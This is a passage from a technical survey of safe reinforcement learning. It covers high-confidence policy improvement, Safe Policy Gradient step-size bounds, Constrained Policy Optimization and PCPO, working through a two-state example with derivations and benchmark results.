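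Long tasks are a bigger obstacle. According to *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019), the variance of importance-weighted estimates grows exponentially with the length of a run. For its comparisons, *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) ran the 2015 method with δ as high as 0.9 or 1, which means a confidence of 10 per cent or none. Its own method avoids importance weights. It counts how often each action occurs in each state and copies the old policy wherever the count is too low. It guarantees, with probability above 1 − δ, that the new policy's return is at least the old one's minus a small loss ζ. Counting works only if states recur often enough, and *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) reduces the amount of data needed for environments whose structure is partly known.

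Other recent work tries to get more out of the test. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) keeps the split but lets the learner defer to the baseline policy when it is unsure. The test then bounds the difference between the two policies directly. *SNPL* (2025) drops the split. It adds random noise to the selection of candidates so that the choice depends little on any one data point, and widens the bounds to cover the remaining dependence. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) computes bounds that hold simultaneously for all candidates in a fixed list. Both methods save data, but their safety theorems are asymptotic, meaning that they hold in the limit of many samples. *Hi-CoLA* (2026), which is about controlling transit vehicles that can leave their fixed route, trains a policy to maximise the lower bound itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human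 Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the candidate-and-test scheme to a separate measure of harm.

### Steps too small to do harm

If an update is small enough, it can't lower the return, and no test is necessary. Kakade and Langford worked out how small for policy iteration. Their conservative policy iteration doesn't switch to the greedy policy but mixes it in with a small weight α:

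π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′.

Let A be the average advantage of π′ over the states that π visits, and R the largest reward. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and R, the return then rises by at least

αA/(1 − γ) − 2α²R/(1 − γ)².

The first term is the expected gain, and the second is a penalty for visiting different states. The penalty shrinks with the square of α, so the gain exceeds it when α is small enough. The best choice is α = (1 − γ)A/(4R), which guarantees a gain of A²/(8R). For γ = 0.99, R = 1 and a fairly large advantage of 0.1, α is 0.00025, so the new policy follows the greedy one in one decision out of 4,000.

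Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues made the next refinement in *Safe Policy Iteration* (2013). Their method searches for the policy with the highest lower bound on improvement and stops when it can't find an improving one. The journal version explains that small changes help because action values estimated under one policy predict the performance of another well when the two visit similar states. But these guarantees can require a lot of data. When Thomas and colleagues tried conservative policy iteration on a 16-square grid, it needed more runs than their plots covered to make a single change.

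Pirotta's group also derived the first such bounds for gradient steps, in a separate 2013 paper limited to Gaussian policies. Papini and colleagues extended the approach to a wider class of policies in 2019 and revised their analysis in 2022. Their guarantee applies to what they call smoothing policies, whose action probabilities change gently with the parameters. A class of policies is smoothing if three averages over actions stay below fixed constants, in every state and for all parameters:

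E‖∇log π_θ(a|s)‖ ≤ ξ₁,

E‖∇log π_θ(a|s)‖² ≤ ξ₂,

E‖∇²log π_θ(a|s)‖ ≤ ξ₃.

Two common policies, the Gaussian and the softmax, qualify if they compute their actions from fixed, bounded features. The Gaussian policy adds normal noise to a weighted sum of the features, and the softmax policy turns weighted sums of them into action probabilities.

The constants limit how sharply the return can bend. If no reward is larger than R in size, no action value is larger than R/(1 − γ). It follows from the policy gradient theorem that the gradient of any state's value has a length of at most ξ₁R/(1 − γ)², and the gradient of any action value at most γ times that. The matrix of second derivatives of J is an average of products of these quantities. Adding up their largest possible sizes gives

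‖∇²J(θ)‖ ≤ L = R/(1 − γ)² · (2γξ₁²/(1 − γ) + ξ₂ + ξ₃).

So the gradient can't change by more than L times the distance the parameters move. Now follow the straight line from θ to θ′ = θ + Δθ. A fraction t of the way along, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most tL‖Δθ‖. Integrating over t from 0 to 1 produces a factor of ½, and the result is

J(θ′) − J(θ) ≥ ⟨Δθ, ∇J(θ)⟩ − (L/2)‖Δθ‖².

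L already allows for the worst shift in visited states possible in any environment with rewards up to R, so the new policy's state-visitation distribution doesn't appear. The learner therefore needs no model and no data from the new policy, but its steps must be small enough for the worst such environment.

For a step along the exact gradient, Δθ = α∇J, the right-hand side becomes (α − α²L/2)‖∇J‖². It is positive for step sizes below 2/L and largest at 1/L, where the guaranteed gain is ‖∇J‖²/(2L). In the example, the second derivative of J is −4 everywhere, so L = 4. (We can read L directly off the return here, even though the policy isn't smoothing because its ∇log π contains 1/p, which is unbounded near zero.) From p = 0.05, where the gradient is 0.8, a step size of ¼ takes the learner to p = 0.25, with a guaranteed gain of 0.64/8 = 0.08. The true gain is also 0.08, because J is a parabola.

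### Estimated gradients and the number of runs

A real learner has only an estimate ĝ of the gradient from N runs. Suppose that, with probability 1 − δ, the error is at most ε/√N for a known ε. The step size with the best guarantee is then

α = (1/L) · (1 − ε/(√N·‖ĝ‖)),

and the guaranteed gain is (‖ĝ‖ − ε/√N)²/(2L). Both formulas require the margin ε/√N to be smaller than ‖ĝ‖. Otherwise the true gradient might be zero or point the other way, and the only step with a guarantee is no step at all.

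In the example, ε = 10 is about right for 95 per cent confidence near p = 0.05. Suppose the estimate happens to be correct, at 0.8. With 100 runs the margin is 1, so the learner must still stay where it is. With 625 runs the margin is 0.4 and the step size is 0.125, so the learner moves to p = 0.15, with a guaranteed gain of 0.02 and a true gain of 0.06.

The number 625 comes from a second calculation. More runs always improve the guarantee, but each run costs something, so Papini and colleagues maximise the guaranteed gain per run. This fixes the step size at 1/(2L) and the batch size at

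N = 4ε²/‖ĝ‖².

N depends on an estimate that can only be made from the runs, so their algorithm, Safe Policy Gradient, keeps adding runs until the batch is large enough for its own gradient estimate. The next table continues the example, again with correct estimates.

| p before the update | Return | Gradient | Runs needed | p after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.8 | 625 | 0.15 |
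| 0.15 | 0.105 | 0.4 | 2,500 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.120 | 0.2 | 10,000 | 0.225 |
| 0.225 | 0.124 | 0.1 | 40,000 | 0.2375 |

Each update halves the distance to the optimum and needs four times as many runs as the one before. The fourth update uses 40,000 runs to raise the return by less than 0.001.

The algorithm gives update k a failure probability of δ_k = δ/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities add up to at most δ over any number of updates, so the guarantee covers the whole of training. How much this correction increases the batch size depends on the inequality used to derive ε. The 2019 version used Chebyshev's inequality, which makes the batch size proportional to 1/δ_k, so the correction alone makes the batch 5,050 times larger at the hundredth update than at the first. The 2022 version assumes that large errors are exponentially rare, which holds for both kinds of policy above. With a total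 δ of 0.05, this reduces the factor to about 2.6.

The constant L has shrunk as well. For a Gaussian policy with standard deviation σ and features of length at most φ, the original value is

L = 2φ²R/(σ²(1 − γ)²) · (1 + 2γ/(π(1 − γ))),

where π is the number 3.14. Yuan and colleagues showed in 2021 that the last bracket is unnecessary. With γ = 0.9 and φ, R and σ all equal to 1, this lowers L from about 1,350 to 200, and with γ = 0.99 from 1.3 million to 20,000. But even the smaller constant rises a hundredfold between the two, and it quadruples whenever σ is halved. A nearly deterministic controller, which is what most engineers would want on a real machine, gets almost no safe step.

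In the 2022 revision, Papini and colleagues tested the algorithm on a one-dimensional control problem with L ≈ 200. The return rose steadily, as guaranteed, and faster than with their earlier method for Gaussian policies, which usually took steps less than a hundredth as long. On the harder task of balancing a pole on a cart, they required only that the return stay above a set fraction of its best level so far, and looser limits led to faster learning. But an ordinary policy gradient with the same small step size and a fixed batch of 100 runs showed no significant oscillation either. The extra runs therefore provided a guarantee on this task but no visible improvement in behaviour, and the researchers call their own settings over-conservative.

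The method fails completely on some problems. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of 50 states in which two actions lead away from the goal and one leads towards it. An agent that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal. Until then it sees no reward, so every gradient estimate is zero and no batch is large enough to permit a step.

An algorithm can move faster by updating its safe step size instead of using a single worst-case constant. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Model-free Policy Gradient Methods for LQR with Stochastic Data* (2025) does this for linear systems with quadratic costs, where the safe step size depends on the current cost. Earlier work calculated the step size once, from the initial controller. Recalculating it at every update lets the steps grow as the controller improves, without performance ever getting worse.

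Papini and colleagues leave to future work a guarantee for neural networks that learn their own features. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves monotonic improvement for its method of training language models, but assumes that the curvature has a finite bound. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same inequality to prove a similar result for exact gradients, which have none of the sampling error that makes the batches so large in the example. *Deep SPI* (2025) limits the change in behaviour instead of the change in parameters, by keeping the ratio of new to old action probabilities between 2 − C and C, for some C between 1 and 2. Its improvement theorem assumes finitely many states and actions. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* provides some practical evidence by adding a lower-bound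 guarantee to two standard deep learning algorithms, DQN and DDPG. In classical control tasks, the guarantee held consistently and performance matched or beat every baseline.

### What a rising return can hide

These methods protect people and equipment only to the extent that the return measures danger. Every update in the table increases the return and so counts as safe. Yet the updates also raise the probability of entering the hazard from 0.25 per cent at p = 0.05 to 5.6 per cent at p = 0.2375, because the extra detours add more to the return than the extra accidents subtract. A statistical test of the return would not flag these updates, since the return does increase.

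The designer could make the penalty larger. With a penalty of w instead of 2, the best policy is p = 1/(2w), which enters the hazard with probability 1/(4w²), so w must be 5 to keep that probability at 1 per cent. But this calculation requires a formula for the return, which nobody has for a real task. Ray and colleagues raised this difficulty about fixed penalties, and a guarantee of monotonic improvement does not solve it. A return-based test can also reject a harmless policy, because a robot that is safe but slow has a low return too.

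*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* applies monotonic improvement to two signals, the return and a separate measure of risk. It adjusts the direction of each update so that the return rises and the risk falls. A bound on curvature, like the one above, gives a step size that is safe for both, and this step size doesn't depend on how strongly the two gradients conflict. The conflict does affect how much the learner gains. In the two-state example, whose single parameter raises reward and risk together, the gain has to be zero.

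## Constrained Policy Optimization: judging the next policy on the current policy's states

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) keeps reward and cost separate and sets a threshold on the cost. Before each update, the learner uses the current policy's runs to forecast a candidate policy's cost and accepts only candidates whose forecast is within the threshold. The forecast assumes that the next policy will visit the same states as the current one. Achiam and colleagues, who designed the method for neural networks, worked out how large an error this assumption can cause and limited the size of each update to keep the error small.

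### The surrogate cost

To use the performance difference lemma, the learner would need to know which states a candidate π′ visits. CPO uses the current policy's states instead and forecasts the candidate's cost return as

J_C(π) + 1/(1−γ) · E[ A_C^π(s,a) ],

where s follows d^π, a follows π′, and A_C^π is the cost advantage under the current policy π. This forecast is the surrogate cost.

The recorded actions still come from π, so the learner multiplies each sampled advantage by the importance weight π′(a|s)/π(a|s). This weight covers only one action, so it doesn't grow with the length of the run. However, the estimate has an error because it weights states by how often π visits them, rather than how often π′ would.

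The two-state example shows the size of that error. In state A, a candidate with boldness p′ has an average cost advantage of pp′ − p². In B it has p′ − p, which the surrogate multiplies by the old probability of reaching B, p. Adding both to the current cost return gives

p² + (pp′ − p²) + p(p′ − p) = 2pp′ − p².

At p = 0.2 this is 0.4p′ − 0.04, so the unsafe candidate p′ = 0.35 from the earlier example just passes the check, with a forecast that is 0.0225 too low. In general the surrogate is too low by

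p′² − (2pp′ − p²) = (p′ − p)².

One factor of p′ − p in the error is the increase in the probability of reaching B, and the other is the extra cost once there. Both are proportional to the step, so halving the step cuts the error to a quarter. Larger problems behave the same way for small steps, because the surrogate and the true cost return have the same value and gradient at the current policy and differ only as the policy moves away from it.

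The sign of the error depends on the problem. With separate parameters for the two states, the error is (p_A′ − p_A)(p_B′ − p_B), which is negative if the agent takes more detours but behaves more carefully in B. With a shared parameter, the error is never negative, so the surrogate never overestimates the cost.

### Bounding the error

Achiam and colleagues bound the error for any two policies. Let Ā(s) be the average cost advantage of π′ in state s, and ε its largest absolute value over all states. The surrogate is wrong by

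1/(1−γ) · Σ_s (d^π′(s) − d^π(s)) · Ā(s),

which is at most ε/(1−γ) times the total difference between the two state-visitation distributions. What remains is to limit that difference without knowing d^π′.

The closed form for state visits helps here. Both (I − γP_π′)d^π′ and (I − γP_π)d^π equal (1−γ)μ, because both policies start from the same states. Setting them equal and rearranging gives

d^π′ − d^π = γ(I − γP_π′)⁻¹(P_π′ − P_π)d^π.

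The product (P_π′ − P_π)d^π describes how differently the two policies move on from the states that the current policy visits. The inverse matrix adds up all the later consequences. Two policies can differ in where they go next only as far as they differ in their actions, so the entries of that product add up, in absolute value, to at most twice the average of

D_TV(s) = ½ Σ_a |π′(a|s) − π(a|s)|,

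the total variation distance between their action probabilities. The inverse can magnify this by at most 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1−γ). Putting the pieces together,

J_C(π′) ≤ surrogate cost + 2γε/(1−γ)² · E[D_TV(s)],

where s now follows d^π, the distribution for which the learner has data.

The advance on earlier work was to average the distance between the two policies over the current policy's states. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) has a similar bound for the return, but it uses α, the distance between the policies in the state where they differ most. Its proof pairs the policies so that they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − α in every state, so they still agree after t steps with probability at least (1 − α)^t. *Muesli* (2021) states the result as an error of at most 4α²γε/(1−γ)², where ε is the largest advantage of any action. A learner can't find the state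 where the policies differ most by sampling, but it can estimate an average over the states it has visited.

### The trust region

CPO controls the average difference with a trust region, a set of policies close enough to the current one for the surrogate to be useful. It measures closeness by the KL divergence,

D_KL(s) = Σ_a π′(a|s) · ln( π′(a|s)/π(a|s) ),

and requires the average over visited states to be at most δ. Pinsker's inequality says that D_TV is never more than √(D_KL/2), so the trust region limits the average total variation distance too. If the surrogate cost is within the threshold d, the true cost return satisfies

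J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γε/(1−γ)².

This is CPO's safety guarantee, and in practice it rules out almost nothing. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the last term is 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted cost return above 100, so the guarantee excludes nothing. In their experiments, Achiam and colleagues used the same δ with γ = 0.995, which raises the term to about 560 if ε is still 0.1. The largest possible cost return is then 200, and their thresholds were 10 or less.

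Discounting the two-state example by 0.99 hardly changes its costs, and the surrogate's error for the step from 0.2 to 0.35 is still only 0.022. Even the version of the bound that uses the total variation distance directly allows an error of 5.3, about 240 times as much. The bound is this loose because it must also hold in environments where a single different action affects the next hundred steps and leads to the worst possible state, whereas every episode in the example ends after two steps.

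*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends CPO's analysis to a stricter constraint, notes that such bounds loosen as γ approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks. The bounds also leave out errors in the estimated advantages and cost returns, so even the figure of 140 assumes perfect estimates.

### The guaranteed update and the practical one

Achiam and colleagues do describe an update that satisfies the constraint every time. It includes the possible error in the constraint itself:

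surrogate cost + β·√(average D_KL) ≤ d, with β = √2·γε/(1−γ)².

Constrained Policy Optimization puts a similar penalty on the reward side, so the return never falls. If the first policy is feasible, the learner is always permitted to keep its current policy.

Unfortunately, the policy can barely change at each step. With the numbers above, β is 1,400, so a learner whose cost return is a full unit below the threshold could move only until the KL divergence reached about 0.0000005, one twenty-thousandth of the usual limit. The coefficient also contains ε, a maximum over all states, including those that no run has reached. Achiam and colleagues expected the steps to be too small in practice and replaced the penalties with the trust region.

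The algorithm people call CPO is this second version. The 2017 paper describes it as an approximation to the guaranteed update, but also presents the method as the first for neural networks to guarantee constraint satisfaction throughout training. That guarantee applies only to the first version, which nobody runs. *ProSh* (2025), which proposes a method that restricts actions directly, also criticizes trust-region methods in general for providing no formal guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training.

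The practical version can still work much better than its bound. In the two-state example, the KL divergence for a small step is roughly (p′ − p)²/(2p(1 − p)). With δ = 0.01 and exact estimates, a learner that starts at p = 0.2 makes these updates:

| Update | New p | Surrogate cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.257 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| 2 | 0.318 | 0.098 | 0.101 |
| 3 | 0.316 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

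The trust region rules out the jump to 0.35. The second update still crosses the threshold by about 1 per cent, and the third corrects it. The correction works because each forecast starts from the measured cost of the current policy, so the error in one forecast doesn't carry over to the next.

### Computing a step

Finding the best policy in the trust region exactly is too expensive for a neural network. CPO therefore replaces the reward and cost surrogates with straight lines and the KL divergence with a quadratic. Let x be the change in the parameters, g the reward gradient, b the cost gradient, and c = J_C(π) − d, which is negative when the policy has cost to spare. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence. The problem becomes

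maximise g·x subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

It has thousands of unknowns but only two constraints, so it is easier to solve through its dual, which has one unknown per constraint. Let λ be the Lagrange multiplier for the cost and κ the one for the trust region. At the solution, the gradient of

g·x − λ(c + b·x) − κ(½xᵀHx − δ)

is zero, and therefore

x = (1/κ) · H⁻¹(g − λb).

The learner moves towards more reward, minus λ times the direction of more cost, and κ sets the length of the step. If the plain reward step already satisfies the cost constraint, λ is zero. Otherwise both constraints normally hold with equality, and the multipliers have a closed form. With q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and s = bᵀH⁻¹b,

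κ = √( (q − r²/s) / (2δ − c²/s) ) and λ = (r + κc)/s.

In the version of the example with separate parameters, suppose p_A and p_B are both 0.3, for a cost return of 0.09. The reward depends only on p_A, so g = (1, 0), while b = (0.3, 0.3) and c = −0.01. The agent visits A in every run and B in 30 per cent of runs, so H⁻¹ is diagonal with entries 0.273 and 0.91. A plain reward step with δ = 0.01 would go to (0.374, 0.3), with a cost of 0.112. CPO's formula gives λ ≈ 0.46 and goes to (0.371, 0.262). This step keeps 96 per cent of the plain step's gain in reward and limits the cost by making the agent more careful in B. The surrogate cost is 0.100 and the true cost is 0.097.

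CPO calculates λ from scratch at every update, whereas methods that adjust a multiplier gradually throughout training may take many updates to react to a violation.

H⁻¹ is the hardest part to compute. The largest policy network in the 2017 experiments had about 9,000 parameters, so H would have had about 81 million entries. CPO avoids constructing the matrix by using the conjugate gradient method, which approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b from a series of products of H with single vectors. The approximation can fail badly. In a traffic-light task, Yang's team, whose variant of CPO comes up below, used ten rounds of conjugate gradient and ended with more violations than an algorithm that ignored the constraint. Twenty rounds gave a more accurate cost direction and satisfied the constraint better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes CPO as more mathematically structured than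 the most common multiplier method but harder to implement.

### Line search and recovery

The straight lines and the quadratic are themselves approximations, so the learner checks each proposed step before taking it. It calculates the surrogate cost and the average KL divergence of the proposed policy on the recorded data. If either is too high, it shortens the step and checks again, a procedure called backtracking line search.

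The line search catches errors from the linear approximations but not the surrogate's own error, because it uses the same recorded states as the surrogate. In the shared-parameter example with a wide trust region, a proposal of p′ = 0.35 would pass the line search with a surrogate cost of exactly 0.10.

Sometimes a policy is so far above the threshold that no point in the trust region satisfies the constraint. This happens when c is positive and c²/s is larger than 2δ. CPO then ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as the trust region allows:

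x = −√(2δ/s) · H⁻¹b.

Suppose the shared-parameter learner is at p = 0.5, with a cost of 0.25. Two recovery steps take it to 0.429 and then 0.359, at costs of 0.184 and 0.129. The threshold is now within reach of an ordinary update, which brings the learner to 0.319 and a cost of 0.102. The agent runs two more unsafe policies during recovery, and would run more with a smaller δ.

Recovery can also cause a lasting loss of reward. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, study a zero threshold, which is appropriate when any violation is a catastrophe. Their example closely resembles the one here with separate parameters, where the best policy earns the full reward at no cost. But a learner that starts with both parameters at 0.3 is in recovery from the start, and its first step goes to (0.265, 0.182). Recovery reduces both probabilities because fewer detours also mean less cost. Wagner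 and colleagues prove that in their example the probability of the detour can never rise above its starting value, and the agent becomes safer mainly by giving up the reward.

Wagner and colleagues found signs of this in simulation too. On seven tasks with a cost limit of zero, CPO ended with a negative average return on five. In a task where a car drives in a circle, most of CPO's updates were at right angles to the reward gradient or pointed away from it, which suggests that it spent much of its training in recovery. Their method requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the largest possible cost reduction and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. When a simulated point robot had to reach a goal between hazards, this method had an average return of 2.4, compared with −1.5 for CPO. Its cost was 18, about twice CPO's 9.3, and neither was close to zero. They also assume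 that training takes place in simulation, so they do not try to keep the intermediate policies safe.

### The Circle and Gather experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two kinds of task. In Circle, the agent earns reward for running around a wide circle, and each step outside a narrower safe zone counts 1 toward the safety threshold. In Gather, it earns 10 for every apple it collects, and every bomb counts 1 toward the threshold. They trained a simulated point mass and a simulated four-legged "ant" on both tasks, and a simple simulated humanoid with ten controls on Circle only. The thresholds were 5 or 10 for Circle and 0.1 or 0.2 for Gather.

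Every policy was a neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The researchers trained the point mass with 5 random seeds and the other agents with 10. They compared CPO with an unconstrained trust-region algorithm and with a method that learns its multiplier, raising it while the cost is above the threshold and lowering it while the cost is below. They gave the multiplier method the same trust region and line search as CPO to make the comparison fair.

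The unconstrained algorithm broke the constraints, so the tasks required a compromise between reward and cost. CPO came close to satisfying the constraints throughout training in all five combinations, and with the point mass its cost followed the limit almost exactly. The multiplier method usually ended with a safe policy but was less reliable during training. In the ant's Circle task, its cost stayed near the limit until the robot learned to run after about 350 updates. The cost then rose sharply because the multiplier was too small for the new behaviour. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the point-mass tasks but could reduce the reward substantially.

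"Constrained Policy Optimization" also reports tests with the ant using fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50, which led to the problems in Circle described earlier. CPO found a workable penalty automatically at each update.

CPO had an additional safety margin in these experiments, which the researchers call cost shaping. Instead of the cost C, they constrained a larger quantity,

C⁺ = C + Δ,

where Δ is the predicted probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state soon. A small neural network, retrained after each batch, made this prediction for the next 5 steps with the point mass and the next 20 with the other robots. Shaping tightens the constraint and gives the learner a warning before the agent reaches the danger zone, where the plain cost would still be zero. The point mass in Gather did without it because its runs lasted only 15 steps.

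The main comparison shows C⁺ rather than the true cost in every task except that one. In a separate test with the ant that used the true cost, CPO with shaping almost completely avoided the violations that its approximations would otherwise cause. Without shaping, it came close to satisfying the constraint. So the good results depended partly on a learned predictor that the theory doesn't cover.

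The results also depended on tuning. For the ant and the humanoid, the researchers had to give less weight to distant costs when they estimated the cost advantages. Otherwise the estimated cost gradient was much too large, and the algorithm took unsafe steps. They chose the weight by trying three values.

### Harder tasks

CPO did much worse in later tests by its lead author, which contradicted the 2017 comparison. In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) ran CPO without cost shaping on the 18 constrained tasks of Safety Gym, and it failed to enforce the limit in nearly every one. Its average excess over the threshold was 59 per cent of that of a standard algorithm that ignored the constraint, while methods with learned multipliers mostly kept to the limit.

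The surrogate cost had stayed within bounds, so Achiam concluded that the surrogate approximated the true cost poorly on these tasks. Each forecast starts from the latest measured cost, so one bad forecast can't explain violations that last to the end of training. The forecasts must have repeatedly underestimated the cost, as we would expect from the shared-parameter example.

More recent results are better but still uneven. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) reports tests of CPO on the successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds per task. CPO stayed well within the limit when it taught an ant and a humanoid to move at a safe speed, with final costs of 19.6 and 18.3. In the four navigation tasks, where a robot has to avoid hazards on its way to a goal or a button, the final costs were 25.0, 26.9, 27.4 and 33.3. An overshoot of 8 or 10 per cent may be acceptable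 if the cost stands for wear on a motor, but it is harder to accept if the cost counts collisions with people. These figures also leave out any overshoot earlier in training.

Several newer methods keep CPO's design but change one part of it. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) still uses the current policy's states, the linear constraint and a recovery step, but adds a term to the cost. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) uses a barrier to reshape the trust region so that the region contains only safe policies, and shows that CPO's bounds still apply.

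### Projection instead of recovery

The most direct answer to the recovery problem is Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization, or PCPO. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, split each update in two. The learner first takes the best reward step in the trust region and ignores the cost. It then moves the result to the nearest point that satisfies the linear cost constraint. If y is the reward step, the complete update is

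x = y − max(0, (c + b·y)/(bᵀL⁻¹b)) · L⁻¹b.

The matrix L determines what "nearest" means. With L = H, the learner measures distance by the KL divergence between policies, and with the identity matrix it uses the ordinary distance between parameters.

Bou Ammar and colleagues also projected the parameters after a gradient step, but onto a region specified in advance. PCPO re-estimates its region from the surrogate cost at every update, so errors in the surrogate also affect the region.

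As long as the cost gradient isn't zero, a nearest point always exists, so PCPO never needs a separate recovery step. In the shared-parameter example, starting from p = 0.5, the reward step raises p to 0.571 and the projection lowers it to 0.35. This update cuts the cost from 0.25 to 0.1225, whereas CPO's first recovery step cuts it only to 0.184.

The projection is faster because it is allowed to leave the trust region. The step from 0.5 to 0.35 has a KL divergence of about 0.045, more than four times the limit. Yang and colleagues account for this in their bounds. For a feasible policy, the bound on the cost is the same as CPO's. If the policy exceeds the threshold by c, they replace δ with δ + c²/(2s), which is 0.055 here, so the guarantee for the next policy weakens as the current violation grows.

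When the current policy is safe, projecting afterwards can gain slightly less reward than CPO's joint calculation. In the version with separate parameters, PCPO with the KL projection goes from (0.3, 0.3) to (0.365, 0.269), while CPO went to (0.371, 0.262).

The choice of projection also affects where learning stops. With the KL projection, PCPO can stop at the threshold only where the reward and cost gradients point in the same direction. Such a point is a KKT point, meaning that it satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. With the ordinary distance, PCPO can stop where H⁻¹g lines up with b, which is generally a different point. In the experiments, the ordinary distance led to fewer violations when H was hard to estimate, and the KL projection led to steadier gains in reward.

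Yang and colleagues tested both versions on Circle and Gather with the point mass and the ant, and on two traffic tasks, one controlling traffic lights and the other a group of self-driving cars at a bottleneck. Averaged over all tasks, PCPO had less than a third of the constraint violations of the best earlier methods and about 15 per cent more reward. In the point-mass Circle task, it reached the same reward as CPO with one sixty-sixth of the violations. Neither method used cost shaping.

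However, the settings probably favoured PCPO. The experiments used a KL limit of 0.0001, a hundred times smaller than in the original CPO tests. The length of CPO's recovery steps is proportional to the square root of this limit, so the steps were ten times shorter, while PCPO's projection back to the threshold has no such limit. In the shared-parameter example, CPO with this smaller limit would need more than 25 updates to return from p = 0.5 to the threshold, while PCPO would still reach 0.35 in one.

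PCPO has done less well in later comparisons with other settings. In the tests by Belouadah and colleagues, PCPO's final return on the ant task was 1,729 at a cost of 18.5, while CPO's was 3,056 at 19.6. PCPO also had a lower return on the humanoid task, 4,706 against 6,213. When Wagner and colleagues set the limit to zero, PCPO and CPO had negative average returns on the same five tasks. In one of them, which required a simulated swimmer to keep its speed down, PCPO's final cost was 73, while CPO's was close to zero.

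## Predicting the next policy's cost without reusing old states

Constrained Policy Optimization predicts a candidate policy's cost by assuming that the candidate would visit the same states as the current policy. A learner with a differentiable simulator doesn't need this assumption, because it can calculate how a change in the policy's parameters changes the states visited. In a small environment, the learner can first choose how often to visit each state and then work out the policy.

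### Discounted forecasts and undiscounted limits

Most safety benchmarks, including Safety Gym, limit the undiscounted sum of costs over a run of fixed length. The advantage-based surrogate of Achiam and colleagues instead adds up discounted costs over an endless run, and its factor of 1/(1−γ) rules out setting γ to 1. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* that this mismatch leads to unsafe updates.

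Suppose a run lasts 300 steps, γ is 0.99, and a new policy avoids a cost of 1 at step 10 but incurs a cost of 2 at step 250. The real total cost rises by 1. With discounting, the avoided cost counts for 0.90 and the new cost for 0.16, so the forecast falls by 0.74 and the update looks safer. Knowing exactly which states the new policy will visit wouldn't help, because the error comes from the discount weights. The surrogate also includes costs that would arise only after the run has ended.

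Dai and colleagues measured the error on a toy task in which an agent moves along a line in steps of at most 0.2 and incurs a cost that depends on its position. The total cost over 100 steps must not exceed 8. They divided the forecast's error by the actual change in cost. Always predicting no change would score exactly 1, and the advantage-based forecast sometimes did worse.

In *e-COP*, Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024) adapt advantages to finite runs by deriving a version of the performance difference lemma with a separate advantage for each time step and no discounting. This removes the mismatch, but the lemma still averages over the states that the new policy visits. They also point out that the best policy for a finite run depends on the time left. For instance, a shortcut that causes damage ten steps later does no damage within the run if taken in the last nine steps.

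### Differentiating the cost along a run

Dai and colleagues drop the advantages and use the slope of the true cost return:

forecast = J_C(θ) + Δθ · ∇J_C(θ).

They obtain the gradient from a differentiable simulator, a programme that calculates the next state as s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t) and can also supply the derivatives of F. The learner runs the policy forwards and then goes through the run backwards. At each step it works out u_t, the amount by which the remaining cost would change if something nudged the state s_t. If the cost depends only on the state,

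u_t = ∂C/∂s_t + u_{t+1} · (∂F/∂s_t + ∂F/∂a_t · ∂π_θ/∂s_t).

The first term is the immediate effect on cost, and the second is the effect through all later states. Adding up u_{t+1} · ∂F/∂a_t · ∂π_θ/∂θ over the run gives the gradient.

Take a cart that starts at position 1 and moves twice, with s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t and the controller a_t = −θs_t. Each position it reaches costs its square. With θ = 0.2 the cart reaches 0.8 and then 0.64, for a total cost of about 1.050. Going backwards, u₂ = 2 × 0.64 = 1.28 and u₁ = 2 × 0.8 + 1.28 × 0.8 = 2.624. A higher θ moves the cart further towards zero, so the gradient is

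−(2.624 × 1 + 1.28 × 0.8) = −3.648.

Suppose a gentler controller, θ = 0.15, would save energy. The forecast cost is 1.232 and the true cost is 1.245. The forecast accounts for the first position's effect on the second and misses only the curvature of the cost. Halving the step to θ = 0.175 cuts the error to about a quarter, from 0.0125 to 0.0031.

In principle, the policy gradient theorem gives the same gradient without a simulator's derivatives. Dai and colleagues tried a simple estimator based on the theorem on the toy task. For the smallest updates, its average relative error was 0.34 on runs of one step, 3.1 on runs of ten and 36 on runs of 100. The simulator's gradient had an average error of 0.14 or less in every setting. The simple estimator's large errors probably come from noise, since it multiplies the total cost of a run by a sum of random terms that gets longer with the run.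 Dai and colleagues say instead that it fails to capture how a new policy changes the states visited, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the estimator's expected value includes this effect.

In backward passes through long runs, the derivatives multiply and can explode or vanish. The practical algorithm therefore cuts each run into windows of ten steps and uses a learned estimate of the cost after each window. This estimate takes the time step as an input, since the remaining cost depends on how much of the run is left. It also introduces an error that the theory does not account for.

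### The update and its remaining error

The resulting algorithm, Constrained Gradient-based Policy Optimization (CGPO), solves nearly the same problem as CPO at each update:

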